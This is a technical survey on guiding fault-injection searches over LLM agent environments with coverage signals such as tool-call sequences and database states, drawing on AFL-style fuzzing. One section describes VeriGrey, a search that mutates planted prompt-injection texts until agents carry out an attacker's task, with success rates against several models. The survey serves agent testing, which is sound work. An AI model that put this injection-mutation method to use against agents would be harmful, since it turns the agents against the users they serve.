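# Coverage signals from language-model agent runs for guiding a search over environment faults

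## How a fault search decides what to keep

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading the result of each call before choosing the next. The tools and the files, databases and services behind them form the agent's environment. The scaffold is an ordinary program between the model and the environment that sends the prompts, runs the tool calls, handles retries and enforces limits. Environments often develop faults. For example, a payment service times out, a cache returns last month's record, or a supplier changes the format of its answers. Fault injection means causing such faults on purpose in a test copy of the environment to see how the agent responds.

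There are too many possible faults to test them all, since each tool can fail in several ways, at any of its calls, alone or together with another tool. A fault search therefore introduces faults into the environment, runs the agent, and keeps some of the faults as starting points for new ones. If it kept only the faults that made the agent fail, it would have nothing to build on until the first failure, so it also needs to recognise when a run did something no earlier run had done. A coverage signal is a function that detects this. There are five main candidates for agents: the sequence of tool calls, the states that files and databases reach, the error-handling code that runs in the scaffold, changes in the agent's plan, and behaviour categories assigned by a judge model (a second language model that reads the record of the run).

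### The loop in ordinary fuzzing

The idea of a coverage signal comes from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of machine-made inputs and waits for a crash. The model case is American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski; *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) describes its popular open-source descendant, AFL++. Without the housekeeping, the loop in AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* runs like this:

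1. Pick a seed, one of the inputs in the corpus. The corpus is the set of inputs kept for further mutation, and at the start it holds only the tester's own examples.
2. Mutate the seed, for instance by flipping a bit or overwriting a byte.
3. Run the program on the mutated input and record which parts of the code execute.
4. Compare this record with the archive, which holds what all earlier runs have covered.
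5. If the run covered anything new, add the input to the corpus and its coverage to the archive. If it did not, discard the input. Then go back to step 1.

*Investigating Coverage Guided Fuzzing with Mutation Testing* (2022) presents the fuzzing loop as an algorithm that outputs two separate sets: inputs that crashed the program, and inputs that ran normally and reached new code. The check that decides whether a run failed is called the oracle. AFL's oracle is simple because the operating system reports crashes, but Borgolte (2026) notes in *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* that any unwanted behaviour can take the place of a crash.

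The rest of the search depends on what "new" means in step 5. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which describes AFL's internals and carries a warning about its age, gives the original answer. A compiled program consists of blocks of instructions, and a passage from one block to another is an edge. At compile time, AFL gives each branch point a random number. When a run reaches a branch point, inserted instructions combine its number with that of the previous point and add one to the byte at the resulting position in a 64-kilobyte table. They first shift the previous number by one bit, so that the edge from A to B and the edge from B to A get different positions. Some edges still share a position, about 0.75 per cent in a program with 1,000 branches and 30 per cent in one with 50,000. AFL uses a small table despite these collisions because it can analyse one that size in microseconds.

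Each byte also counts how often the run crossed its edge. AFL sorts these counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a block that had always run once runs twice, its count moves to another bucket and AFL treats that as new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 stays in its bucket and adds nothing. A run's signature, the value of its coverage signal, is its set of edges with their buckets. AFL's keep rule, the test for entry into the corpus, requires the signature to contain at least one edge or bucket that the archive lacks.

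The same document gives a small example. One run passes through blocks A, B, C, D, E, and a second passes through A, B, C, A, E. The second run counts as new because it adds the edges CA and AE. A third run passes through A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, D, E. It looks quite different as a whole, but every edge in it has occurred before, so AFL would drop it if it considered edges alone. The buckets make it new because it crosses AB three times, while the earlier runs crossed AB once each. AFL never compares whole paths. The number of possible paths grows very quickly in a program with loops, and a fuzzer that counted each one as a discovery would keep almost everything.

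A toy program shows why it helps to keep inputs that don't cause a crash. The program crashes only on the four characters "bad!", which it checks one at a time. A random four-byte guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the characters one by one because it keeps inputs that reach new branches. Suppose it has kept "bood", which passes the first check. *Code Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, from the SWEN90006 course notes, puts the number of mutations needed for an even chance of producing "baod" at about 700. That figure fits a mutation that picks one of the four positions at random and overwrites it with a random value out of 256. "baod" passes the second check, so the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it to look for an input that passes the third. Reaching the crash this way takes thousands of mutations in total, compared with billions of random guesses.

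The same thing happens at a larger scale. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes running AFL on a program that expects a JPEG image and rejects anything else at the first byte. AFL started from a text file containing the word "hello" and ended with valid JPEG files, though Gutmann (2016) points out that they do not necessarily show a picture of anything. AFL's developer also compared several forms of guidance on the text utility GNU patch. Blind fuzzing over a comparable number of cycles reached 265 edges, guidance by edges alone reached 2,070, and guidance by edges with buckets reached 2,597. He also found that a fuzzer that repeatedly improves a single best input does hardly better than a blind one. AFL adds new finds to its corpus without automatically replacing the old ones, so the search can follow several incompatible directions at once.

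These are the developer's own measurements on one program. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop*, which tested AFL's design choices in nine experiments on the public benchmark FuzzBench, reports more mixed preliminary results. Some choices correlate with the bugs found or the code covered, while others mainly affect usability and reliability. The keep rule also ignores any difference that the signature leaves out, so the search cannot build on it. Borgolte gives the example of a loop that copies input into a ten-byte buffer. Inputs that fit and inputs that overflow the buffer run through the same code, so the fuzzer may discard an input that is new only in its data, even when it was one step away from a bug.

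### The same loop for agents

Applying the loop to agents means replacing the input with a fault, which is a deliberate disturbance of the environment defined by its type, place, time and parameters. For example, the first call to the search tool might return a reply that is cut off after 200 characters. A mutated fault is an altered version of one that the search has already kept, such as one with the cut moved to the second call or to a different tool.

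Fault searches already exist for conventional software. In *Fuzzing Error Handling Code using Context-Sensitive Software Fault Injection*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues observed that ordinary fuzzers seldom test what a program does when memory runs out or a connection drops, because no input file causes these events. Their tool, FIFUZZ, mutates the errors themselves. It lists the points in a run where an operation could fail, writes 0 for success and 1 for failure, starts with a row of zeros, and flips one entry at a time. Rows that increase code coverage go into a pool for further mutation. Each entry stands for a location together with the chain of calls that led there, so the same operation can succeed at one point in a run and fail at another. In one of their examples, an allocation has to succeed the first time and fail the second time to expose a memory bug; if it fails every time, the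 program exits before it reaches the bug. The same problem arises with an agent's tools, so the definition of a fault includes when it occurs.

For an agent, the tester usually injects the fault at the tool call. *AgentCheck* (2026) sends every call through a layer that records it and can alter the response before the agent reads it. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) similarly uses a stand-in tool that returns an error or a malformed payload. In *AgentCheck*, five agent configurations, on Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, passed an average of 8.6 to 10 cases out of ten under faults in tool execution, but only 4.2 to 5.2 under faults in data quality. Ten cases per fault and configuration is a small sample, though the gap is wide.

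*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects recoverable faults such as timeouts by returning an error message without running the tool, so the environment stays as it was. An injector can also run the tool, let its effects stand, and withhold the answer. The agent reads the same message in both cases, but the database differs.

The run produces a trajectory, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) defines as the sequential record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls, observations and responses. A fault search also needs the environment's state changes, so here a trajectory means the full record of one run's messages, tool calls, tool results and state changes. The tester restores the environment before the next run so that changes left over from one run aren't mistaken for the effect of another fault.

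The oracle is separate from the coverage signal. Gupta's oracle is a function of the environment's initial and final states. For a travel booking, it checks the status and the passenger's name in the reservation record. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in separating the oracle from the coverage signal. Its fuzzer, U-Fuzz, tests how agents use stored memories. Regardless of the failure label, U-Fuzz keeps a mutated test if it retrieves a memory that no earlier test reached or produces a new pattern among the top-ranked memories.

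This is worth copying for faults because an agent that makes a mistake often continues to the end of its task, so the fault behind the mistake may still be a useful parent. A crash ends a program, which leaves little more to learn from the input that caused it. If failure alone were enough to keep a fault in the corpus, though, the search would tend to collect variants of the first failure it found.

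Only the coverage signal lacks a ready counterpart. Edge coverage transfers poorly because, as *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes, an agent that reads a file and an agent that overwrites one can run the same surrounding code. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard to replace it. The loop does not depend on what the signal measures. For example, *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2024) mutates the order of events in a network of machines and counts the states reached in an abstract model of the system. The rest of its loop is much like AFL's.

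Let *t* be a trajectory, *f* the coverage signal, *f*(*t*) the signature and *A* the archive. If a signature is a single value, such as one complete sequence of calls, the keep rule is *f*(*t*) ∉ *A*. If it is a set of small parts, like AFL's edges, at least one part must be missing from *A*. The same trajectories can yield very different corpora under the two rules.

### What a signal has to deliver

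A useful signal must take little compute, have the same value when the same run is repeated, and lead the search to previously unknown failures. A signal can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

Turning a trajectory into a signature takes compute beyond the run itself. AFL needs very little for either. The recommended speed for AFL++ is more than 500 executions a second, or about 43 million a day. Huo and colleagues report that agent runs on long tasks can take more than 40 steps and exceed 100,000 tokens. If such a run lasted two minutes, one worker would complete 720 a day. At that rate, computing a signal from a log adds almost nothing to the compute for each run, but having another model read the whole trajectory adds a substantial amount. A signal that requires repeated runs takes even more compute.

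Stability is the degree to which repeated runs under the same fault give the same signature. AFL++ measures it by briefly rerunning new finds and reports it as a percentage. Most programs score 100. When the score drops far, the fuzzer can no longer distinguish a mutation's real effects from what the documentation calls "phantom" ones. Agents are less stable to begin with, because a language model samples its output and may take a different route each time. Meng, Pîrlea and colleagues (2023) faced an extreme form of this problem in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems*. Their tool, Mallory, injects crashes and network partitions into clusters of machines and records the order of events. In practice, no two runs produce the same record, so every run would count as a discovery if the raw record were the signature. Mallory therefore compresses the record into a summary of which events happened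 before which others.

For agents, the corresponding quantity is the noise floor, the rate at which fault-free reruns produce signatures that are not in the archive. With a noise floor of 20 per cent, a search that tries 100 faults with no effect on the agent will still keep about 20 of them. Coarser signatures lower the noise floor, but it is easy to make them too coarse. In the extreme case, every run has the same signature, so the search can't tell which faults affected the agent.

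The last property is power, the signal's ability to lead the search to unknown failures. The fair test is to run the search with the signal and with blind fault selection, under the same budget, and compare how many distinct failures each finds. Counting new signatures does not measure this. In a second experiment on GNU patch, with AFL's random mutations switched off, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 edges and guidance by edges reached 1,734, but neither found a crash. The full AFL model reached 2,040 edges and found one. The configuration with the most coverage therefore found the only crash, but a single crash is weak evidence that more coverage leads to more failures.

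### A refund agent

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has five tools: `find_order` looks up a purchase, `get_policy` returns the refund rules, `issue_refund` pays the customer, `update_ticket` changes the support ticket, and `send_email` writes to the customer. An orders database stores the orders and refunds. When a tool call times out, the scaffold silently retries it, so the model never sees the first timeout. The oracle compares the final contents of the database with what a correct refund under the current policy would have left there.

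Four faults serve as test cases. Each strikes the first call to one tool and leaves later calls alone.

| Fault | Place | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | `issue_refund` | Commits the refund to the orders database, then reports a timeout |
| B | `get_policy` | Returns an outdated version of the refund policy in the normal format |
| C | `find_order` | Returns malformed JSON, the structured text format in which the tools reply |
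| D | `update_ticket` | Delays a correct reply by a moment, well within the scaffold's time limit |

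## Sequences of tool calls

The refund agent handles an ordinary claim by calling `find_order`, `get_policy`, `issue_refund`, `update_ticket` and `send_email`, in that order. A list like this is the most obvious replacement for AFL's edges. An agent can act on its environment only through its tools, so a fault that changes what the agent does often changes which tools it calls, their order, or their arguments. The list is also very easy to collect.

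### Logging the calls

To collect the sequence of tool calls, the tester puts a wrapper around each tool, which is a function that takes the same arguments as the tool. Zhang and colleagues describe the wrapper in VeriGrey, their search tool for agents. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper adds the tool's name and arguments to the run's list, calls the real tool and returns its result unchanged. In Python this takes one extra line at each tool. Someone has to find the right places in the code first, but many agents use a framework that already marks them, or reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools.

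A fault search needs such a layer anyway, because the injector has to intercept the calls. A single layer can serve both purposes, as in *AgentCheck*.

If the scaffold retries calls, a wrapper above the retry code logs one entry for each call the model makes, while a wrapper below it logs one entry for each attempt that reaches the tool. The refund agent's scaffold retries timeouts silently, so the same run can produce two different lists depending on where the wrapper is.

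### From sets to whole sequences

The tester must then decide how much of the list goes into the signature. The coarsest choice is the set of tools the run used. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for detecting whether an agent has got worse after a change, defines tool coverage as the number of tools the tests have used divided by the number available. Five tools allow 32 sets, counting the empty one. But if the keep rule requires a tool that no earlier run has used, no run can meet it after the first ordinary refund, which uses all five.

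*One Step at a Time* (2026) compares sets of tools to check whether an agent follows a written procedure. If *N* is the set of expected tools and *C* the set of tools the agent called, the score is |*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|, and a run counts as following the procedure if it scores at least 0.5. A refund agent that looks up the order, reads the policy and emails the customer without paying the refund would score 0.6 and pass. The score ignores order, arguments and results. This looseness is partly deliberate, because the tasks allow several valid orders and some legitimate early exits. A fault search has the same reason to be loose, because its corpus would fill up with harmless reorderings if each one counted as a discovery.

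In a system of several agents, a tester can also record which agent used which tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, read the permitted agent-tool combinations from the workflow's definition and generate requests to trigger each one. They tried this on ten workflows with GPT-4.1 mini, allowing five attempts per combination, and triggered 45 of 65. Many of the misses involved tools several hand-overs away from the agent that receives the request. They ran each evaluation only once, but the result suggests that triggering every combination can take some effort when there are many agents, even though the signal is very coarse.

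Ordered pairs of consecutive calls are the closest equivalent of AFL's edges. The ordinary refund contains four pairs, starting with `find_order` → `get_policy`. Five tools give 5 × 5 = 25 possible pairs, since a tool can follow itself. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, uses two-step patterns because their number cannot exceed the square of the number of action types. In practice a run contains a few dozen such patterns. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) also compares adjacent calls to measure how similarly two models use their tools.

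Pairs of consecutive calls don't record which call came first or last. Suppose a fault makes the agent skip the order lookup and begin with `get_policy`, then issue the refund, update the ticket and send the email. Every pair in this run also occurs in the ordinary one, so the search would discard the fault. It would also discard a fault that makes the agent stop right after issuing the refund. Adding artificial "start" and "end" entries to each list solves this, because start → `get_policy` and `issue_refund` → end are both new pairs. These entries raise the number of possible pairs from 25 to 35, or 36 if a run may contain no calls.

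*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) uses longer windows, of four consecutive actions, to look for patterns that are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Windows of five and six also worked, but four gave the richest set of recurring patterns. With five tools, there are 625 possible windows of four actions.

A fine-grained signature uses the whole sequence of tool names. Five tools allow 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences of length eight. No agent search will exhaust these, but almost any run can now look new. Reading the policy twice instead of once produces a new sequence, and reading it three times produces another. *AgentTrails* (2026), a tool for inspecting agent logs, addresses the same problem. Runs that solve the same task can order calls differently, repeat them or skip steps, so comparing raw sequences isn't enough. *AgentTrails* builds a graph of which calls use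 the output of which other calls. The refund agent can then update the ticket before or after sending the email without changing the graph, as long as neither step uses the other's result. Logs rarely contain these dependencies explicitly, so *AgentTrails* finds some by matching values that reappear in later calls, then uses a language model to correct the graph. A coverage signal could use the matching alone and avoid another model call after every run.

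Bhardwaj also works with whole sequences, which he calls decision paths, and estimates how many remain unseen. He uses a method from ecology for estimating the number of species in an area from a sample. If the tests have produced *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ occurred once and *f*₂ occurred twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). With 60 distinct paths, 40 of them seen once and 10 seen twice, the estimated total is 60 + 1,600/20 = 140, so coverage is 60/140, or 42.9 per cent. If the next run follows a new path, the estimated total rises to about 145 and coverage falls to 42.1 per cent. Bhardwaj acknowledges this effect and shows that it disappears in the long run. The estimate may help a tester judge how much a search has left to find, but it would make a poor keep rule. It also treats the runs as samples from one fixed source, while a fault search keeps changing the faults.

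### Repeated calls and arguments

Collapsing repeated calls makes a sequence coarser, since three policy lookups in a row become one. Without adjacent repeats, the number of sequences of length eight drops from 390,625 to 5 × 4⁷ = 81,920. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) merges repeated actions in graphs of coding-agent runs. On 3,973 runs of two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, merging shrank the graphs by an average of 9.6 to 28.2 per cent, depending on the collection. So repeats are a noticeable part of these runs, but well under half.

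Collapsing repeats would be a mistake for the refund agent, because two calls to `issue_refund` in a row would look like one. Grouping the counts into buckets, as AFL does, is safer. If the signature records whether a call occurred once, twice, or three or more times in a row, it distinguishes a double payment from a single one without distinguishing nine policy lookups from eight.

Names alone can also be too coarse. A coding agent may do most of its work through a single shell tool, so its list of tool names is mostly one word repeated. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* sorts actions by type, so that `cd` and `pwd`, for example, count as navigation. A tester can treat arguments the same way by replacing each exact value with a bucket. For `issue_refund`, the amount could become "zero", "below the order total", "equal to it" or "above it". An order number could become "the order in the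 ticket" or "some other order". Bhardwaj's boundary coverage similarly counts how many parameters the tests have tried at or near their minimum or maximum.

Exact arguments are rarely usable because the agent words its emails slightly differently each time, so almost every run that sends one would count as new. Even with arguments grouped into buckets, the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of the five tools has four argument buckets, there are 20 distinct calls, 400 ordered pairs and 25.6 billion sequences of length eight. It is safer to include argument buckets in pairs than in whole sequences.

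Some failures are hard to see without the calls' arguments, though. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies agents whose write operations fail partway and includes two runs by Claude Opus 5.5. In one, the agent posts an announcement to LinkedIn, gets a timeout and posts it again. The first post then takes effect late, so the announcement appears twice. In the other, the agent repeats a post to Mastodon but uses an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request, so only one post appears. Both runs repeat the tool `social_publish`, and the key is in the arguments. Bucketing calls by whether they include a key would be enough to capture that difference.

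### VeriGrey's search

VeriGrey uses tool sequences to guide a search for prompt injections, which are texts that an attacker plants in the data an agent reads so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. It mutates these texts where a fault search would mutate faults, but the search loop is otherwise similar.

A campaign begins with one user task and a list of injection tasks, each with an initial text. VeriGrey runs the agent once on every initial text and stores the tool sequences in its archive. It then picks a text from the corpus, has a language model write one or more variants, and runs the agent once on each. If the agent carries out the injected task, VeriGrey saves the variant as a finding. Otherwise, VeriGrey adds the variant to the corpus if the run's tool sequence is not already in the archive.

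Successful variants therefore never become parents, although they can in U-Fuzz. VeriGrey's rule makes sense when the list of goals is fixed and one success per goal is enough, but a fault search has no such list.

The archive also determines how many variants VeriGrey makes from each text, a quantity that fuzzing researchers call energy. VeriGrey makes one variant if the text led to a new tool, another if it led to a new transition between tools, and another if it led to a new sequence. A new transition always makes the whole sequence new, and a new tool nearly always brings a new transition. A text in the corpus that only reordered known transitions therefore gets one variant, a text with a new transition gets two, and a text with a new tool usually gets three. VeriGrey thus uses whole sequences to select texts for the corpus, and uses transitions and tools to decide which of those texts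 get extra variants. A fault search could copy this scheme directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated environments for office work, messaging, travel and banking. They ran one campaign for each of its 97 user tasks, with an average of 8.7 injection tasks per campaign. A campaign ended after 100 agent runs, or earlier if every injection task had succeeded. The success rate is the share of injection tasks that the agent carried out at least once.

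With GPT-4.1, VeriGrey reached 70.7 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for a search that ignored tool calls. That gap says little about the signal because the two searches also wrote their variants differently. A better comparison is the ablation, in which Zhang and colleagues switched off one part of VeriGrey and left the rest in place:

| Injection tasks | With feedback | Without feedback | Loss in points |
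|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 79.1% | 9.0 |
| Medium | 30.1% | 20.2% | 9.9 |
| Hard | 43.3% | 21.6% | 21.7 |
| All | 70.7% | 59.6% | 11.1 |

The success rate on hard tasks fell by half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hard tasks usually taking more steps, since the feedback favours texts that lead to long and unusual sequences. This fits the toy program with "bad!", where keeping partial progress also helped. However, the method of writing variants had a larger overall effect. When they removed it and kept the feedback, success fell to 44.0 per cent.

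### What the ablation removed

The ablation does not show how much of the 11.1-point gain comes from keeping inputs with new tool sequences. Without feedback, VeriGrey kept every variant and gave every text the same number of mutations, so the ablation removed both the rule for keeping inputs and the rule for allocating mutations. The gain could come mostly from giving three mutations to a text that reached a new tool. Separating the two effects would require running the search with each rule on its own, and Zhang and colleagues do not report such runs.

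The version of VeriGrey without feedback may differ in a third way. Normally, the language model that writes the variants receives the tool calls from the agent's previous attempt and can use them to work out where the attempt went wrong. The version without feedback is described as using no information from tool calls. If that means the model doesn't receive them either, part of the loss comes from less informed mutations, not from losing the coverage signal. A fault mutator that moves a timeout from the first call to the second wouldn't have this information with or without feedback.

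It is also unclear how strict the keep rule was. Zhang and colleagues usually describe the signal as the tools an agent chooses and their order, which suggests that it includes only tool names. But the label that their wrapper appends to the list also contains the arguments, and they mention no step that removes or simplifies them. Read literally, their description means that VeriGrey compares exact arguments as well as names.

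The explanation for the gain depends on which reading is right. If VeriGrey compared names, the keep rule filtered out many variants and may have contributed much of the gain. If it compared exact arguments, most runs that wrote a message or searched for a phrase would have counted as new, and the rule would have kept nearly everything, much like the version without feedback. The gain would then have to come from the effort rule or the better-informed mutations. A trial on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, shows why comparing arguments might still be useful. On one injection task, the agent tried to comply and failed twice, using a new shell command each time, before a later attempt worked. A list of tool names might have shown no progress between these attempts.

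VeriGrey runs each variant only once. Since an agent may take a different route on an identical rerun, some variants presumably entered the corpus by chance. One successful run is also enough to count as a finding, so findings may be hard to reproduce. The campaigns were not repeated either. Still, an 11-point gap across roughly 840 combinations of user task and injection task is unlikely to be pure chance, even though combinations that share an environment are not independent.

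The ablation used only GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. The full VeriGrey also beat the search without tool calls by 10.6 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 points on Qwen-3 235B, but how much of those gains came from feedback is unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, one of ten malicious add-ons worked in its original form, and nine worked after VeriGrey mutated them. This comparison also tests the whole search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

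The main difficulty in applying the result to faults is that prompt injection suits this signal unusually well. An attacker wants the agent to do something outside the user's task, which normally requires calls the agent would not otherwise make, so a new call is often a step towards success. Under many environment faults, the agent continues with its usual task and makes its usual calls, but with wrong information. The ablation is good evidence that some form of tool-call feedback can help a search for unwanted actions, but it is only a reason to try the signal in a search over faults.

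### The refund agent's calls

The four faults from the refund example show where the signal would work and where it would fail, assuming that the archive contains only the ordinary refund and that the agent responds to each fault in the most likely way.

| Fault | Logged calls | New pair of names? | New if the amount is included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrapper above the retry code | Same as usual | No | No |
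| A, wrapper below the retry code | `issue_refund` twice in a row | Yes | Yes |
| B, old policy changes the amount | Same as usual | No | Depends on the buckets |
| C, malformed order data | `find_order` twice in a row | Yes | Yes |
| D, short delay | Same as usual | No | No |

The set of tools is the same in every row, so it would detect none of the faults. Pairs work well for C and D. The agent receives unreadable order data and calls `find_order` again, which creates the new pair `find_order` → `find_order`. The short delay has no effect, so the search is right to drop it.

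Fault B is harder to detect. Suppose the current policy deducts a 10 per cent restocking fee and the outdated one doesn't. For an order of £50, the agent refunds £50 instead of £45, but the names and order of the calls stay the same. Grouping refunds into buckets relative to the order total would reveal the change, since the refund moves from "below the total" to "equal to it". Buckets by size, such as £10 to £100, would not. The tester has to choose the right buckets before knowing what the failure looks like. If the outdated policy instead led the agent to pay a refund it should have refused, the tool names alone would reveal the fault, because `issue_refund` would appear in a run that should not contain it.

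Kahani and Bagherzadeh found the same weakness in a small trial of fault injection. They had a tool return malformed data to a customer service workflow and checked that the agent attempted the expected call, didn't crash and gave a reply without the raw error message. Both test cases passed, even though in some replies the agent had produced plausible-looking content from the malformed data. This weakness matters because faults in data quality caused most of the failures in *AgentCheck*.

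With Fault A, whether the log shows the repeated call depends on where the wrapper is. In the LinkedIn example, the model itself repeated the post, so any log of its calls would contain both attempts. The refund agent's scaffold repeats the payment without reporting the repeat to the model. A wrapper above the retry code logs only one call to `issue_refund`, and the run looks normal.

A wrapper below the retry code logs both attempts, but it would log the same two calls after a harmless timeout in which the first attempt paid nothing. If the search tries the harmless timeout first, the pair `issue_refund` → `issue_refund` is already in the archive when it tries Fault A, so it discards Fault A. Logging the amounts does not distinguish the two runs, because both attempts are for the same refund. The runs differ only in the orders database, which contains one refund after the harmless timeout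 and two after Fault A.

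## File and database states reached

Stored data can distinguish the two timeouts that the call log could not. A signature taken from files and databases can be used to compare runs by what the agent left behind, regardless of how it worked. The hard part is deciding which differences count as new, because two runs that did the same thing rarely leave identical bytes.

### From stored data to a signature

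Take the £50 order with the 10 per cent restocking fee again. After an ordinary run, the refunds table contains one new row:

`refund_id: r_8f3a, order: 1017, amount: 45.0, created_at: 14:02:07`

The first step is to record what a run changed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents work with replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar that store their state as database tables. It saves all tables before and after each run and matches rows by primary key, the column that identifies a row. Rows whose key appears only after the run are insertions, rows whose key appears only before it are deletions, and a pair (*x*, *x*′) with the same key but different contents is an update. Files can be compared in the same way, using a list of paths with a hash of each file's contents.

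The tester can also log every write. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes EffectMatch, which was built to check an agent's changes before they become permanent. It attaches triggers to the tables, which are procedures that the database runs automatically when something writes to a table. The log therefore includes writes that the agent never requested. In the paper's main example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and another trigger in the database inserts a notification. A log also records writes that cancel out, such as adding a row and then deleting it, which a comparison of snapshots would miss.

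Next, the tester removes values that vary by chance. Pysklo and colleagues give each task a list of fields to ignore, such as `updated_at`. In the refund row, the tester can delete `created_at`. If the support ticket refers to the random `refund_id`, deleting it from both tables would also delete the link between them, so the tester can instead replace it with a stable label, such as "first refund on order 1017". Similarly, EffectMatch matches new shopping cart items by their contents and references, so their system-assigned identifiers may differ, but it keeps the identifiers of items that were there before the run.

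The remaining data needs a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each value. *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026) describes how an intermediary can turn 34 into 34.0, or switch between equivalent Unicode forms, which changes a dataset's checksum but not its data. Using one number format, text encoding and column order prevents this. Sorting the rows removes differences caused only by the order in which the database returned them.

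Sorting must keep duplicate rows, because the two refunds that Fault A causes are identical once their identifiers and times are removed. A program that stores rows as a set would merge them, and the signature would no longer show the double payment. SQL's `EXCEPT`, which Pysklo and colleagues use to compare tables, also removes duplicates, but this is safe in their case because the rows still have their primary keys. EffectMatch compares multisets, which record how often each item occurs.

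The tester then projects the data, keeping only chosen fields, and hashes the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string that is, for practical purposes, unique to that text. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, writes the expected and final databases in canonical form and compares their SHA-256 hashes. It leaves login data out of the hash because some tasks allow several valid ways to authenticate. When the hashes differ, the benchmark lists the differences between the databases. A fault search should store the canonical text next to each hash, since the hash alone doesn't show what changed.

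The comparison itself is fast: 500 changes took EffectMatch about 3 milliseconds.

The snapshot has to come late enough to include delayed effects. In the LinkedIn example, the first post took effect only after the agent had posted again, so an early snapshot would have shown only one post. The signature also has to exclude the injector's own changes. A tester could implement Fault B by altering the reply from `get_policy` or by putting the old policy into the database. With the second method, the final database contains the old policy whatever the agent does, so every new policy fault would enter the corpus even if it didn't affect the agent.

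### Final states, visited states and differences

The simplest signature is one hash of the final state. It works well for finding different kinds of failure, because a double refund and an excessive refund produce different hashes. It is much worse at guiding the search towards a first failure. If the signature uses the same fields as the refund agent's oracle, every passing run has the same signature, so after the first ordinary refund the search would keep only faults that made the agent fail.

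Hashing the state after every tool call can reveal effects of a fault that the final state doesn't show. Suppose a fault makes the agent refund £50, but the agent rereads the policy and corrects the amount to £45. The oracle passes the run, and the final state is the usual one. The intermediate state with the £50 refund is new, so the search keeps the fault. The fault is a good parent for new test cases because adding a second fault that blocks the correction would leave the wrong refund in place.

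In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give other reasons to look at intermediate states. They list eight ways tool calls can have the wrong effects on the outside world, some of which leave nothing wrong in the final state. In one, the software around an agent sends a payment, gets no confirmation, and issues a refund without checking whether the payment went through. If the payment went through, the final balance is correct only by luck.

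Recording visited states can make harmless reordering look new. The refund agent makes three writes that don't depend on one another's results: the refund, the ticket update and the email, if the test environment stores sent mail. It can make them in 3! = 6 orders, but these orders pass through only 2³ = 8 distinct states, including the start and the end. If the signature is a set of states and the archive stores each state separately, harmless reordering can add only a few states after the first run. If the signature is the whole sequence of states, each of the six orders counts as new. Ten independent writes would give 1,024 states and about 3.6 million orders.

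A third choice is to record how the final state of the faulted run differs from that of a reference run without faults. For one task with one fixed reference run, the keep rule makes the same decisions as it would using the final state itself, because two runs differ from the reference in the same way exactly when they have the same final state. The difference is useful when a search covers several tasks. Two customers' orders never produce the same final database, but "one refund more than in the reference run" can describe a run for either customer. The reference run should be correct, and the tester should reuse it, because a fresh one each time would bring the agent's random variation into every comparison.

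### Choosing the fields

Like a signature of tool calls, a projection can be so fine that every run looks new, or so coarse that different situations look the same. The table below shows both errors for the refund agent. The archive contains one ordinary refund of £45, and the signature covers the final state. A harmless run can be a rerun without faults, a run with the short delay of Fault D, or a run where the agent looks up the order again after the malformed reply of Fault C. Fault A leaves two refunds of £45, and Fault B leaves one of £50.

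| Fields in the signature | Harmless run | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows with identifiers and times | New | New | New |
| Number of refund rows | Not new | New | Not new |
| Distinct refund amounts | Not new | Not new | New |
| Total refunded: below, equal to or above the order total | Not new | New | New |

Only the last projection separates both faults from harmless runs. The refund total is £90 under Fault A, which is above the order total, and £50 under Fault B, which is equal to it. But a run that combines the two faults refunds £100, which is also above the order total, so the search would treat it as another case of Fault A. The projection also depends on the tester having thought of comparing the refund with the order total.

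Fault C adds nothing to the final state in any sensible projection, although it appears in the call log. A fault that changes only what the agent reads does not affect the final state unless the agent then writes something different.

Free text is the most common source of signatures that are too fine. As with call arguments, the signature has to omit the exact wording of emails and ticket notes, or reduce it to something like whether an email was sent to the customer. Source code causes the same problem for coding agents. Two correct repairs of the same bug rarely match character for character, so hashing the file contents makes nearly every run count as new. Lists of changed files and passing tests are coarser and more useful. The signature should leave out caches, logs and temporary files.

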